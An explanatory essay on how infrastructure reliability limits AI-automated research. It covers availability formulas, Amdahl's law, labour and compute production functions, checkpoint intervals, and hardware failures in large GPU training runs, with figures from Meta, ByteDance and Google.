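# Operational reliability as a limit on automated AI research

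## The research loop and the terms used to measure reliability

Operational reliability is the extent to which an organisation can count on its computing services to work as users need. For an AI laboratory, these services include the training clusters (large groups of specialised chips that train models together), the systems that run finished models, and the sites that store and test code. When these services fail, people have to repair them, sometimes at night. Reliability affects the pace of AI research because AI agents (language models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) now do much of the coding and experimenting in the laboratories that build them.

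Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase. One employee said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which Anthropic suspects is a little high.

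If agents can write and launch experiments four or ten times as fast as people did, the clusters, test systems and repair crews they depend on may not keep up. The agents could then lose the time they saved to waiting for repairs.

### One experiment, step by step

The research loop is the repeated cycle of proposing an idea, coding it, testing it on a cluster, judging the result and feeding improvements into the next model. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this loop as three operations. An agent picks a recipe r based on everything tried so far, running the recipe produces a model M = Exec(r), and evaluation gives M a set of scores. The scores are added to the history, and the agent picks again. The delay before the agent learns how a recipe did is the time to run it plus the time to evaluate the model.

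Suppose an agent suspects that a model is weak at mathematics because its training examples contain too many short answers. To form that hypothesis, the agent reads earlier results and needs a working language model to reason with, which often runs on different machines from the experiments. In *ASCEND* (2026), a system that runs scientific computations for individual researchers, a remote provider hosts the language model, which has no direct access to the cluster, so the language model and the cluster can fail separately.

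Next the agent writes a filter for the training data. It needs a repository for the code and a software environment to run it in, and the environment often causes trouble. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 research papers using a cluster of 160 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The researchers write that an agent would waste most of its effort on failed set-ups if it had to assemble its own machine-learning software, so they gave their agents a ready-made base that the agents could not alter.

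If the filter is going into a laboratory's shared code, a person or an automated reviewer checks it, and then continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the change before it merges. A self-contained research system can skip the review. Zhou and colleagues, for example, let their agents run experiments without approval. A big laboratory can't skip review of its shared code, and at Anthropic human review has already become a bottleneck.

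The job then goes to the cluster, where a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to free chips, queues it, starts it and monitors it. When the run ends, an evaluation service scores the new model on benchmarks, and the agent reads the scores and decides whether to keep the filter.

| Step | What it depends on | What stops if that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Model service, record of past results | No new ideas, though running jobs carry on |
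| Write code | Model service, code hosting, software environment | Agents cannot write, save or run changes |
| Review | Code hosting, model service for automated review, people | Changes pile up |
| Test | CI machines | Changes wait, or go in untested |
| Run | Scheduler, chips, network, storage | Jobs crash, stall or never start |
| Evaluate | Chips, saved models, evaluation service | Finished models sit without scores |
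| Decide | Model service, experiment records | Results exist and no agent acts on them |

The model service appears in four of the seven rows. This dependence is new, because an agent can't do anything while its model is down, whereas a human researcher can still think about the next experiment during a network outage. A laboratory's serving capacity, the computing power available to run trained models for customers and its own agents, has therefore become an input to research.

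An outage also disrupts more work when agents run jobs at a faster rate. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) submitted about 150 jobs to a shared cluster in ten weeks, or two a day, so most one-hour outages would probably not affect it. Zhou and colleagues' four agents, each with eight GPUs, ran 500 jobs in 104 hours, or nearly five an hour. Those agents made every research decision themselves, but the system still had an operator (a person or another agent) whose duties included keeping the machines running and recovering the ones that dropped out.

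### Availability and the terms around it

Engineers have standard terms for measuring reliability. Many come from Google, where site reliability engineering (SRE) began as the practice of running services with software engineering methods and explicit reliability targets.

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation that someone must respond to, and an outage is an incident in which the service is unusable. Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average running time before a system fails. For example, a cluster that fails ten times in 1,000 hours of running has an MTTF of 100 hours. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to restore service after a failure. If those ten repairs took 20 hours in total, the MTTR is two hours.

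Availability is the share of time in which a service works as its users need. A service alternates between running and being down. On average it runs for one MTTF and then stays down for one MTTR, so a full cycle lasts MTTF + MTTR, and the working share of the cycle is

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

The cluster above has an availability of 100/102, or about 98%. In *An Introduction to Dependability*, Patterson (2002) calculates an availability of 99.96% for a small disk system with an MTTF of 55,555 hours and a one-day repair. He also warns against treating such figures as forecasts, because they hold only if parts fail independently, and one failed fan can overheat a whole cabinet.

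Percentages this close to 100 are hard to grasp, so engineers convert them into allowed downtime. In a 30-day month, which has 720 hours, 99% availability allows 7.2 hours of downtime and 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes, as shown in the table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016).

Availability also falls when a service depends on several components at once. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, defines a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes the service that relies on it to malfunction too. Suppose an agent needs the cluster, the storage system and the model service to work, and each is up 99% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up only 97% of the time, and the agent loses 21 hours a month instead of the seven it would lose if it needed only one of them. Google's rule of thumb is that a critical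 dependency needs one more nine than the service that relies on it, so a 99.9% service should depend on 99.99% components.

The availability formula doesn't count the work a training job loses when it crashes. A cluster that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to fix has 99% availability, and so does one that runs for 9.9 hours and takes six minutes to fix. Both are down 7.2 hours a month. After a crash, a training job goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and repeats the work done since. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work per crash on average. The first cluster fails about seven times a month, so the job repeats under four hours of work. The second fails 72 times, so the job repeats 36 hours.

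Instead of using clock time, Google usually measures availability as the share of requests that succeed, according to its *Embracing Risk*, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. The same method works for batch jobs, so a laboratory could count the share of submitted experiments that finish properly. That is arguably closer to what a researcher cares about than whether the cluster was nominally up.

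Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level objective (SLO) as a target for a measured level of service. For example, an SLO might require that 99% of submitted jobs start within ten minutes. The error budget is 1 minus the SLO. It is the amount of unreliability a service may have before its team must slow changes and repair it. With a 99.9% SLO and a million requests in four weeks, the error budget is 1,000 failures.

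Toil is manual, repetitive operational work that grows with the service and leaves no lasting improvement. Restarting crashed jobs by hand every morning is toil, unlike writing a program to restart them. Google's *Eliminating Toil* reports that reliability engineers spend about a third of their time on toil on average, below Google's limit of half.

### How operations could slow research

The obvious loss is machine time. While a cluster is down its chips do nothing, and the downtime figures above capture this directly.

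Repeated work is a separate loss, as the two clusters with equal availability showed, and a crash can waste a whole experiment if nobody repairs it. *AlphaLab* (2026), another automated research system, makes up to two attempts to repair a failed experiment, and it puts repairs ahead of new experiments because they recover GPU time already used. Agents seem decent at simple repairs. During the 27-day campaign in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a language model tried to fix failed runs 64 times and succeeded at the first attempt in 52. But the common fixes were for problems such as missing files or jobs running out of memory, which are easier to fix than a failing network switch.

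Waiting can happen without any failure. A job sits in the queue because other jobs hold the chips, or an agent pauses because the model service is full, yet every system involved may be meeting its objectives. Waiting slows research less when the agent has other work to do. Zhou and colleagues designed their system so that jobs run in the background and each agent keeps several experiments in progress. Waiting slows research most when the next decision depends on a single result that hasn't arrived.

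Repairs also take engineers away from research. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, wasting machine time and losing work. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. The company would normally expect it to take an engineer two to three days.

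Outage records also leave out the delays that caution causes. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Under his sample policy, a team that has used up its four-week error budget halts every release except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. This protects users but also stops improvements from reaching them. If developers keep writing code during a freeze, the held-back changes accumulate, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is then almost inevitable when shipping resumes.

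Agents make this worse simply by producing more changes. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that Google's engineering organisations are aiming for four times as many code changes. They expect "soak times", the periods a new release must run without trouble before it is rolled out further, to become a bottleneck. Rolling back a bad release also gets riskier, because it may remove dozens of good changes that went in afterwards.

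### What makes a constraint binding

The binding constraint on the research loop is the input whose relaxation would speed up the loop most at the current margin. The idea is familiar from development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses it to decide which of a poor country's many problems its government should tackle first. The paper assigns each distortion a multiplier λ, the direct gain from reducing that distortion slightly, and recommends starting where λ is largest. The largest distortion may not have the largest λ. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do next to nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in.

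Frequent outages also don't show, on their own, that reliability is limiting research. Suppose a test system can check 200 code changes a day but averages 190 because it is down 5% of the time, and its users complain constantly. If the laboratory's reviewers get through only 100 changes a day, perfect uptime would not increase the number that merge. If automated review then raises the reviewers' pace to 400, the test system becomes the bottleneck. Fixing its outages would allow ten more changes a day, while doubling the number of test machines would allow 190 more. So even when a piece of infrastructure is the bottleneck, its reliability may be a minor part of the problem.

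A laboratory might have few incidents because it releases changes slowly and often freezes releases, in which case operations are still slowing its research considerably.

Economists have tests for telling these situations apart. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, list four signs that an input is binding, and they apply fairly well here. The input should command a high price, so a laboratory would give up a lot of new chips or staff for more reliable ones. Relaxing the constraint should increase output, so more experiments would finish each week after a reliability project. People should be trying to work around the constraint, perhaps by paying for a second model provider. And those who need little of the input should do better than those who need a lot, so projects that fit on one machine would outpace projects that need the whole cluster.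 Santos and Hani add that these signs mean little for one input in isolation, because a constraint binds only relative to the others.

Zhou and colleagues come close to running the second of these tests. They believed that as agents get smarter, the bottleneck moves from having plausible ideas to the difficulty of executing and checking them, so they built a system to remove that difficulty. With the system in place, the clearest limit they saw was the variety of ideas. All four agents were copies of one model, and they settled early on much the same recipe and tried few alternatives. No comparison team worked without the system, so the size of the gain is unknown. The campaign also used 32 GPUs and a four-billion-parameter model, a scale at which an operator can recover lost machines one by one.

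## How lost time in one stage slows the whole loop

Suppose one turn of the research loop takes ten days: six of coding, three of cluster time and one of operational delay from crashed jobs and broken test systems. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.6 days and the turn takes 4.6. The operational delay is still one day, but its share of the turn rises from 10% to about 22%.

Reliability matters more when a turn takes 4.6 days than when it took ten. Removing the one-day delay would have made the ten-day loop 1.11 times as fast (10/9), and it makes the 4.6-day loop 1.28 times as fast (4.6/3.6). Perfect operations can't speed up the loop any further, because the three days of cluster time remain. Halving the cluster time instead would make the loop 1.48 times as fast (4.6/3.1).

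### Amdahl's law

The calculation above uses Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little extra processors help when part of a program must run in sequence. If a fraction P of the work becomes N times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N).

Here P is 0.6 and N is 10, so the speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or 2.17. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 2.5, since four days of other work would remain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, which take the place of processors. The part that doesn't speed up is the share of a task new enough to need human thought.

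Operational delay takes up a large share of the loop only when the other stages have become much shorter. If extra chips also cut the cluster time from three days to one, each turn takes 2.6 days, and operational delay accounts for 38% of that. Removing the delay then makes the loop 1.63 times as fast.

Something similar happens in ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted AI coding tools. Developers with the full set of tools made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The paper attributes the gap to the human steps that follow coding, such as review, so the result supports the general pattern but doesn't show that operations cause it.

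Amdahl's law also has a weakness: it assumes a fixed split between the work that speeds up and the work that doesn't, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out. A laboratory that codes faster can try more ideas in the same ten days instead of writing the same code sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, for this case.

If a researcher used to spend half the day coding and can now code eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.78, because it counts only the time saved on the old amount of code. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, instead assumes that extra code is useful, with diminishing returns. Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before, and from that figure Kwa's simplest model gives a 2.8-fold rise in what a researcher produces. That may be too high, because AI-written code can be wordy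 and some of it is barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

When ten experiments run in parallel, a one-day delay that holds up all of them slows the loop less per experiment than ten separate delays would. But the clusters and test systems also have ten times as many jobs to handle.

### Services in series

A day of operational delay usually comes from many small failures in different services. If five services fail independently and each is available 99.5% of the time, all five are up together about 97.5% of the time (0.995⁵). In a 30-day month, each service is down for 3.6 hours, and an agent that needs all five loses about 18 hours.

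The 18 hours are close to the worst case, because independent outages rarely overlap and the agent loses nearly the five services' combined downtime. If one network fault took down all five services together, the agent would lose only 3.6 hours. *The Calculus of Service Availability* therefore counts a shared component only once, however many services rely on it. The multiplication also applies only to services that the agent needs at the same moment. A training job that is already running can usually continue while the code-hosting site is down.

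Backups help less when they tend to fail at the same time. Suppose a laboratory can use either of two model providers, each with 99% availability. If they fail independently, both are down for about four minutes a month. If both rent machines in the same data centre, and it is down 0.5% of the time, the laboratory loses at least 3.6 hours a month. The Google engineers give a similar example with stored data. Three copies with 99.9% availability each would together give nine nines of availability if they failed independently, but in practice "the correlation is never zero" and the real figure is far lower.

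Retries help with brief, random errors. If 1% of calls to a model fail at random, an agent that tries each call up to three times will see all three attempts fail about once in a million calls. During an outage, all three attempts fail, and the service receives three times its normal traffic. If it can handle only 1.5 times its normal traffic when it restarts, it may go down again. Google's systems reduce this risk by waiting a fraction of the allowed time before sending a second call to a different pool of servers, and a bit longer before sending a third.

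A fallback turns an outage into a slowdown. If an agent can switch to a weaker model and work at half its usual pace, it loses only half an hour of work in an hour's outage. This assumes that the weaker model's mistakes don't take time to undo.

Tight availability targets leave little time to detect and fix an outage. In the Google article's main example, a service aims for 99.99% availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Its five dependencies, each 99.999% available, use up 26 of those minutes. The service expects one full outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of it, equal to 1.6 full outages, so the remaining time allows about 17 minutes for each. Detection takes two minutes and the engineer on call takes five to start work, which leaves ten minutes to fix the problem. A research cluster can tolerate much more downtime, but a laboratory can use the same calculation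 to see where it loses time.

All these figures are rough. *Availability with dependencies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that multiplying availabilities gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The survival of long agent runs

Availability doesn't tell a laboratory how often a long piece of work gets through without interruption. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance that a run of length t finishes before the first failure is

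exp(−t/MTTF).

Suppose each of the five services fails every 500 hours on average and takes two and a half hours to repair, which gives the 99.5% availability used above. Together they fail about every 100 hours. An agent that needs all five and doesn't save its progress has an 89% chance of finishing a 12-hour run, 79% for a 24-hour run and 19% for a week-long run.

The time lost to restarting grows even faster. An agent that starts over after every failure needs, on average, MTTF × (exp(t/MTTF) − 1) hours of running time to finish. For the week-long run that is 437 hours, or about 18 days, plus repair time. If the agent saves its files and notes every ten hours and can resume from them, it needs 177 hours, a little over a week. Saving state shortens this run more than doubling the MTTF to 200 hours would, since an agent that saved nothing would still need 263 hours.

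Published task lengths are a poor guide to t. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but the model may finish them much sooner. A better example is the company's April 2026 project in which agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety. With an MTTF of 100 hours, a single run of that length would have a 0.03% chance of finishing without a failure. If ten agents shared the work equally, each would run for 80 hours. If the failures come from services that all ten share, there is a 45% chance that no agent is interrupted. But if each agent runs on its own machine and the machines fail independently, the chance that all ten finish without interruption is again 0.03%.

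The formula underestimates a run's chance of finishing without a failure when failures come in clusters, as they would after a bad software release. Suppose a system fails once every 50 hours on average in half of all weeks and never in the other half. Its average failure rate is one per 100 hours, but a 100-hour run has a 57% chance of finishing without a failure instead of 37%. A laboratory could delay its longest runs until a new release has proved stable.

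### Labour and compute in one formula

So far an hour lost has counted as an hour lost. But when a model service fails, a laboratory loses research labour, and when a cluster fails it loses compute for experiments. Economists combine two inputs like these in a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r).

R is research output, L is research labour (human and AI) and C is experiment compute. The parameter a is the weight on labour, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution σ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A higher σ means easier replacement.

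If a = 0.5 and r = −1 (so σ = 0.5), and agents have raised labour L to 10 while compute C is still 1, then R = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.818. Losing 2% of labour lowers L to 9.8 and R to 1.815, a drop of about 0.2%. Losing 2% of compute lowers C to 0.98 and R to 1.785, a drop of about 1.8%. The second failure reduces R nearly ten times as much as the first, though both would appear in an outage log as 2%.

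With r = −1 the function has the same form as Amdahl's law, since 1/R = 0.5/L + 0.5/C. Each input contributes a delay, and abundant labour has already made the labour delay small. The answer changes with σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (L = 10, C = 1) | Output lost if labour falls 2% | Output lost if compute falls 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
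| 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

In the bottom row the ranking reverses, and an outage of the model service slows research more than an outage of the cluster. Labour replaces compute so easily there that the plentiful agents do most of the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25, but for AI output and human effort in software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that labour and compute in AI research are substitutes or complements depending on how the estimate is set up.

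Spending shares offer a way to estimate the loss despite this uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that if a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, a 1% loss of any input lowers research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If compute takes 60% of the budget, losing 2% of it lowers research effort by 1.2%. In the paper's worked example, such a laboratory would spend 91% of its budget on compute. The rule understates the effect of a cluster failure when a laboratory can't buy as many chips as it wants, because chips are then worth more to it than their price.

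### What happens during an outage

The production function describes averages over weeks or months. Within a single afternoon, labour and compute replace each other much less easily, and losing one can mean losing the other too.

Suppose a model service goes down for eight hours and the cluster's queue holds three hours of jobs. The cluster finishes the queue and then sits idle for five hours. Over a 30-day month, the laboratory has lost 1.1% of its AI labour and 0.7% of its compute. With σ = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, this reduces the month's research by about 0.7%. If the queue had held eight hours of useful jobs, the cluster would have stayed busy and the loss would have been about 0.1%. A longer queue can therefore be an easy substitute for a more reliable model service, provided the jobs in it are worth running, which may not be true of jobs that an agent queued before seeing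 the latest results.

A laboratory can also move people and agents to other projects. When one project's cluster fails, its agents can clean data, write the next experiment or use spare chips elsewhere. If this work is 70% as valuable as what they were doing, the laboratory loses only 30% of the value of their time during the outage. But the substitute work probably becomes less valuable as the outage goes on, because people do the most useful tasks first. And if every team moves to the same spare cluster, most will have to wait in its queue.

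There is a little evidence on how people cope without AI tools. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis of GitHub activity during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output over a short period, though they closed fewer issues, the reports in which projects track bugs and tasks. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without the chatbot, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But developers in 2023 wrote most of their code themselves and could carry on without ChatGPT, so this result is weak evidence about a laboratory whose agents write most of the code.

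A single σ can't capture all this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses one constant parameter for how human and AI labour combine, but its documentation says that the real patterns are probably richer and change over time. Labour and compute also aren't fully separate inputs, because AI labour runs on chips. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A power failure in a data centre that hosts both agents and experiments would cut L and C together. If both fell by 2%, output would fall by 2% whatever the value of σ.

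### A lower level or a cap on growth

A laboratory that always loses the same share of its research effort ends up a constant amount of time behind a rival that loses none. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In steady growth, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. In their rough calibration, both triple every year. If one laboratory loses 2% of its effort every year, it and its rival still triple their effort each year, so they progress at the same rate. The first laboratory's efficiency settles about 2% below its rival's, which is about a week of progress. A permanent 10% loss would put it about five weeks behind.

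Other failures multiply with research activity. Each new job has some chance of filling a shared disk or triggering a bug in the scheduler. Suppose one launch in 1,000 takes down a service that every job needs, and each repair takes an hour. The MTTF now depends on how fast agents launch jobs, and availability falls as they speed up:

| Launches a day with no downtime | Availability | Actual launches a day |
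| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.6% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 960 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 7,100 |
| 100,000 | 19% | 19,400 |

The agents can never launch more than 24,000 jobs a day, however fast they become, because every 1,000 launches cause an hour of downtime for repairs. At 100 launches a day, the loss is only 0.4% of the day, so a laboratory that measured its downtime at that stage would conclude that it could ignore the problem.

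The cap isn't permanent. Halving the repair time, or the number of failures per launch, doubles it to 48,000. So does splitting the cluster in two, so that a bad job stops only half of the others. A laboratory would also slow its launches long before availability fell to 19%, so its outage figures would understate the problem. (If each repair needs an engineer, the engineers' hours can set a lower limit still.)

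Feedback from better models increases both kinds of loss. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback, in which AI does all AI research and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. A laboratory that loses research time then ends up with weaker models, which do less research.

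The size of this effect depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raised research effort by 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, based on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, but think this is probably too high. If the 9% figure is right, each 1% loss of efficiency leads to a further loss of about 0.6%. An initial 2% loss would therefore grow to about 5% (2 + 1.2 + 0.72 + ...).

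Above the 15% threshold, the series never converges, and the gap between the two laboratories keeps widening. In the extreme case where all growth comes from the loop itself and progress is proportional to research effort, a constant 2% loss makes every milestone arrive about 2% later. A laboratory that would have reached a given level of capability in two years would reach it about 15 days late. That delay is modest, but a rival could gain a lot in those 15 days if progress is accelerating.

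If the number of jobs that can run is capped, the feedback loop can stall. Better models launch more jobs, but the number that run hardly rises, so the next models improve by less. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" in which AI speeds up one part of an algorithm until the part it can't improve takes up nearly all the running time.

Better models could also raise the cap, by writing code that causes fewer failures or by repairing failures faster. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if tasks are automated fast enough. The table gives an idea of how fast that would have to be for operations. If launches triple every year, the repair time per launch has to fall by two-thirds every year just to keep availability constant.

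## Hardware failures in large training runs

Failures became more frequent each time laboratories that train large models moved to a bigger cluster, so they have already had to speed up repairs to keep the same share of useful time. If each recovery takes ten minutes, recoveries take up almost none of the running time on 1,000 chips, but by one estimate they would take up more than half of it on 100,000.

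Adding chips to a large language model's training run usually makes it less reliable, whereas adding servers to a website usually makes it more reliable because the others can take over if one dies. The difference arises because training is synchronous, meaning that all the chips advance step by step together. In each step, every chip uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, which is a proposed correction to the model's parameters. The chips then combine their gradients and update the model before any of them starts the next step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical step at Meta takes about 20 seconds, so if one chip dies, all the others are idle within seconds.

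### Why bigger runs fail more often

If each machine fails at a constant average rate r, its chance of surviving for a time t is exp(−rt), the same formula as for long agent runs. A synchronous run on N machines survives only if all of them do, and if they fail independently, the chance of that is exp(−Nrt). The run therefore behaves like a single machine that fails N times as often:

MTTF = 1/(Nr).

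*FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly ten years, as the usual time between failures for a single GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs has a failure every five or six hours. Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will see its first job failure in under half an hour (26 minutes for 100,000 links).

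This works even if some machines are less reliable than others, because r can be their average failure rate. A few very bad machines can therefore cause a large share of a run's failures, and removing them makes failures much less frequent.

### From a failed chip to a running job

The software first has to detect the failure. The healthy chips often get no error message and wait for data that never arrives. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, times out after about ten minutes by default. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that check every machine directly and detect a missing GPU in 10 seconds and a crashed network card in 30.

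The next step is diagnosis, which is difficult because nearly all of the thousands of stalled machines are healthy. Meta's tool records which machine is waiting for which, then follows the chain to a machine that is holding up others but not waiting for another. Salpekar's team tested it by causing about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time and otherwise included it in a short list of candidates.

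ByteDance often removes machines from a training run without identifying exactly which ones are faulty. Its software compares what the program is doing on each machine, finds the group of machines that differ from the majority, and removes the whole group. This typically removes eight machines when only one or two are faulty. That is a small loss on a job with 1,200 machines, and engineers can test the removed machines later while training continues.

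The job then needs replacement machines. Returning all its GPUs and requesting a new set from the cluster can take up to five minutes at Meta's scale. Meta and ByteDance both keep spare machines ready instead. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases under its estimated daily failure rate, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines.

Restarting gets slower as the cluster grows. The GPUs have to reopen their connections to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs at Meta and about 200 seconds with 98,000. They also have to load the last checkpoint, and the first training step after a restart takes several minutes instead of 20 seconds because the software has to fetch data and compile code again.

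Finally, the job repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint. This can be the largest part of the delay, even when the other stages are fast. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured a recovery on 64 GPUs that already used a pre-started spare and in-memory checkpoints. The recovery took 88 seconds, with 35 spent on set-up and loading and 53 on repeated work.

### Slow machines and silent corruption

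A machine that slows down without failing may not trigger an alarm. It slows the whole run to its own speed, and because every chip then takes longer per step, the usual measurements look equally bad everywhere. Meta's engineers look for the GPU that spends the least time in each exchange of data, because healthy GPUs start the exchange early and wait for the slow one, which starts last and doesn't have to wait.

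*MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. If a slowdown of that length makes each step take 20% longer, the run loses 12 minutes of progress, about as much as it would lose in a full restart, even though it would still count as running the whole time.

Silent data corruption is worse because a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. In synchronous training, the wrong number enters the combined gradient and spreads to every copy of the model. The run may then produce an absurd value and crash, or continue with a slightly damaged model. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, states that the company expected such events to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes them as regular at this scale and notes that training stresses chips enough to expose defects that factory tests miss.

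Finding the faulty chip can take a long time. In a run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. One fault showed up in 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a bad machine, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults at ByteDance.

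ByteDance also finds faulty machines by replaying the job in small groups. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, engineers first run a reduced version of the job on six groups of four neighbours, and the group 12 to 15 gives a bad result. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is the usual case, and that the fault recurs during the replay.

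Google catches corruption much earlier by immediately repeating suspicious steps. Its software can rerun a step exactly and compare intermediate results from each chip, so it can identify a chip that gives two different answers to the same calculation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of the run's steps on suspicion, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. The software usually identified the faulty chip within minutes.

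### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints limit the work lost in a crash, but saving them takes time. The best interval between checkpoints depends on the time needed to save one, c, and on the mean time to failure, M.

If the job saves every τ seconds, it spends about c/τ of its time saving. Each crash destroys half an interval of work on average, and crashes come once every M seconds, which makes the share of time lost to repeated work τ/(2M). The total waste is

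c/τ + τ/(2M).

Raising τ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, that is where c/τ² = 1/(2M), which gives

τ = √(2cM).

This is the Young-Daly formula, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. Daly refined in 2006. At this interval the two kinds of waste are equal and add up to √(2c/M). The formula is an approximation that holds when checkpoints and restarts are short compared with the MTTF.

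If the mean time to failure is three hours and a checkpoint takes ten seconds, the job should save a little under every eight minutes, and it wastes 4.3% of its time. If a checkpoint takes a minute, the job should save every 19 minutes, and it wastes 10.5%. Over a 54-day run, the slower checkpoints waste more than three additional days.

Saving half as often as the formula recommends raises the waste by only a quarter, from 4.3% to 5.4% in the ten-second case, so the exact interval isn't critical. But saving only once an hour would raise the waste to about 17%, almost all of it from repeated work.

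Restarts add to this loss. If each takes R seconds, the job loses a further R/M of its time, so a ten-minute restart adds 5.6% at an MTTF of three hours. Doubling the number of machines halves M, which doubles the restart loss but multiplies the checkpoint loss by only 1.4. At an MTTF of 18 minutes, ten-second checkpoints waste about 14% of the job's time and ten-minute restarts about 56%, so very large runs gain more from speeding up restarts than from speeding up checkpoints.

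### Meta's figures from 2024

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) studied 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. The records covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the cluster's running time, because large jobs fail most often.

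The researchers estimated the failure rate r from jobs with more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure when a server died or when a job and a serious health check failed at about the same time. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one had 2.34, with eight GPUs per server. They suspect that the larger cluster's jobs worked its GPUs harder.

Putting the rate of 6.5 into 1/(Nr) gives the study's projected MTTFs of 1.8 hours for a job with 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours (14 minutes) for one with 131,072. The study reports that the formula matched its records up to about 4,000 GPUs. However, its MTTF of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs doesn't fit. The formula gives about 29 hours for jobs of that size, and the study reports around ten hours for jobs four times as large. The projections for the two larger jobs are probably safer to use than the 7.9-hour figure, though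 they extend the formula far beyond the jobs in the data.

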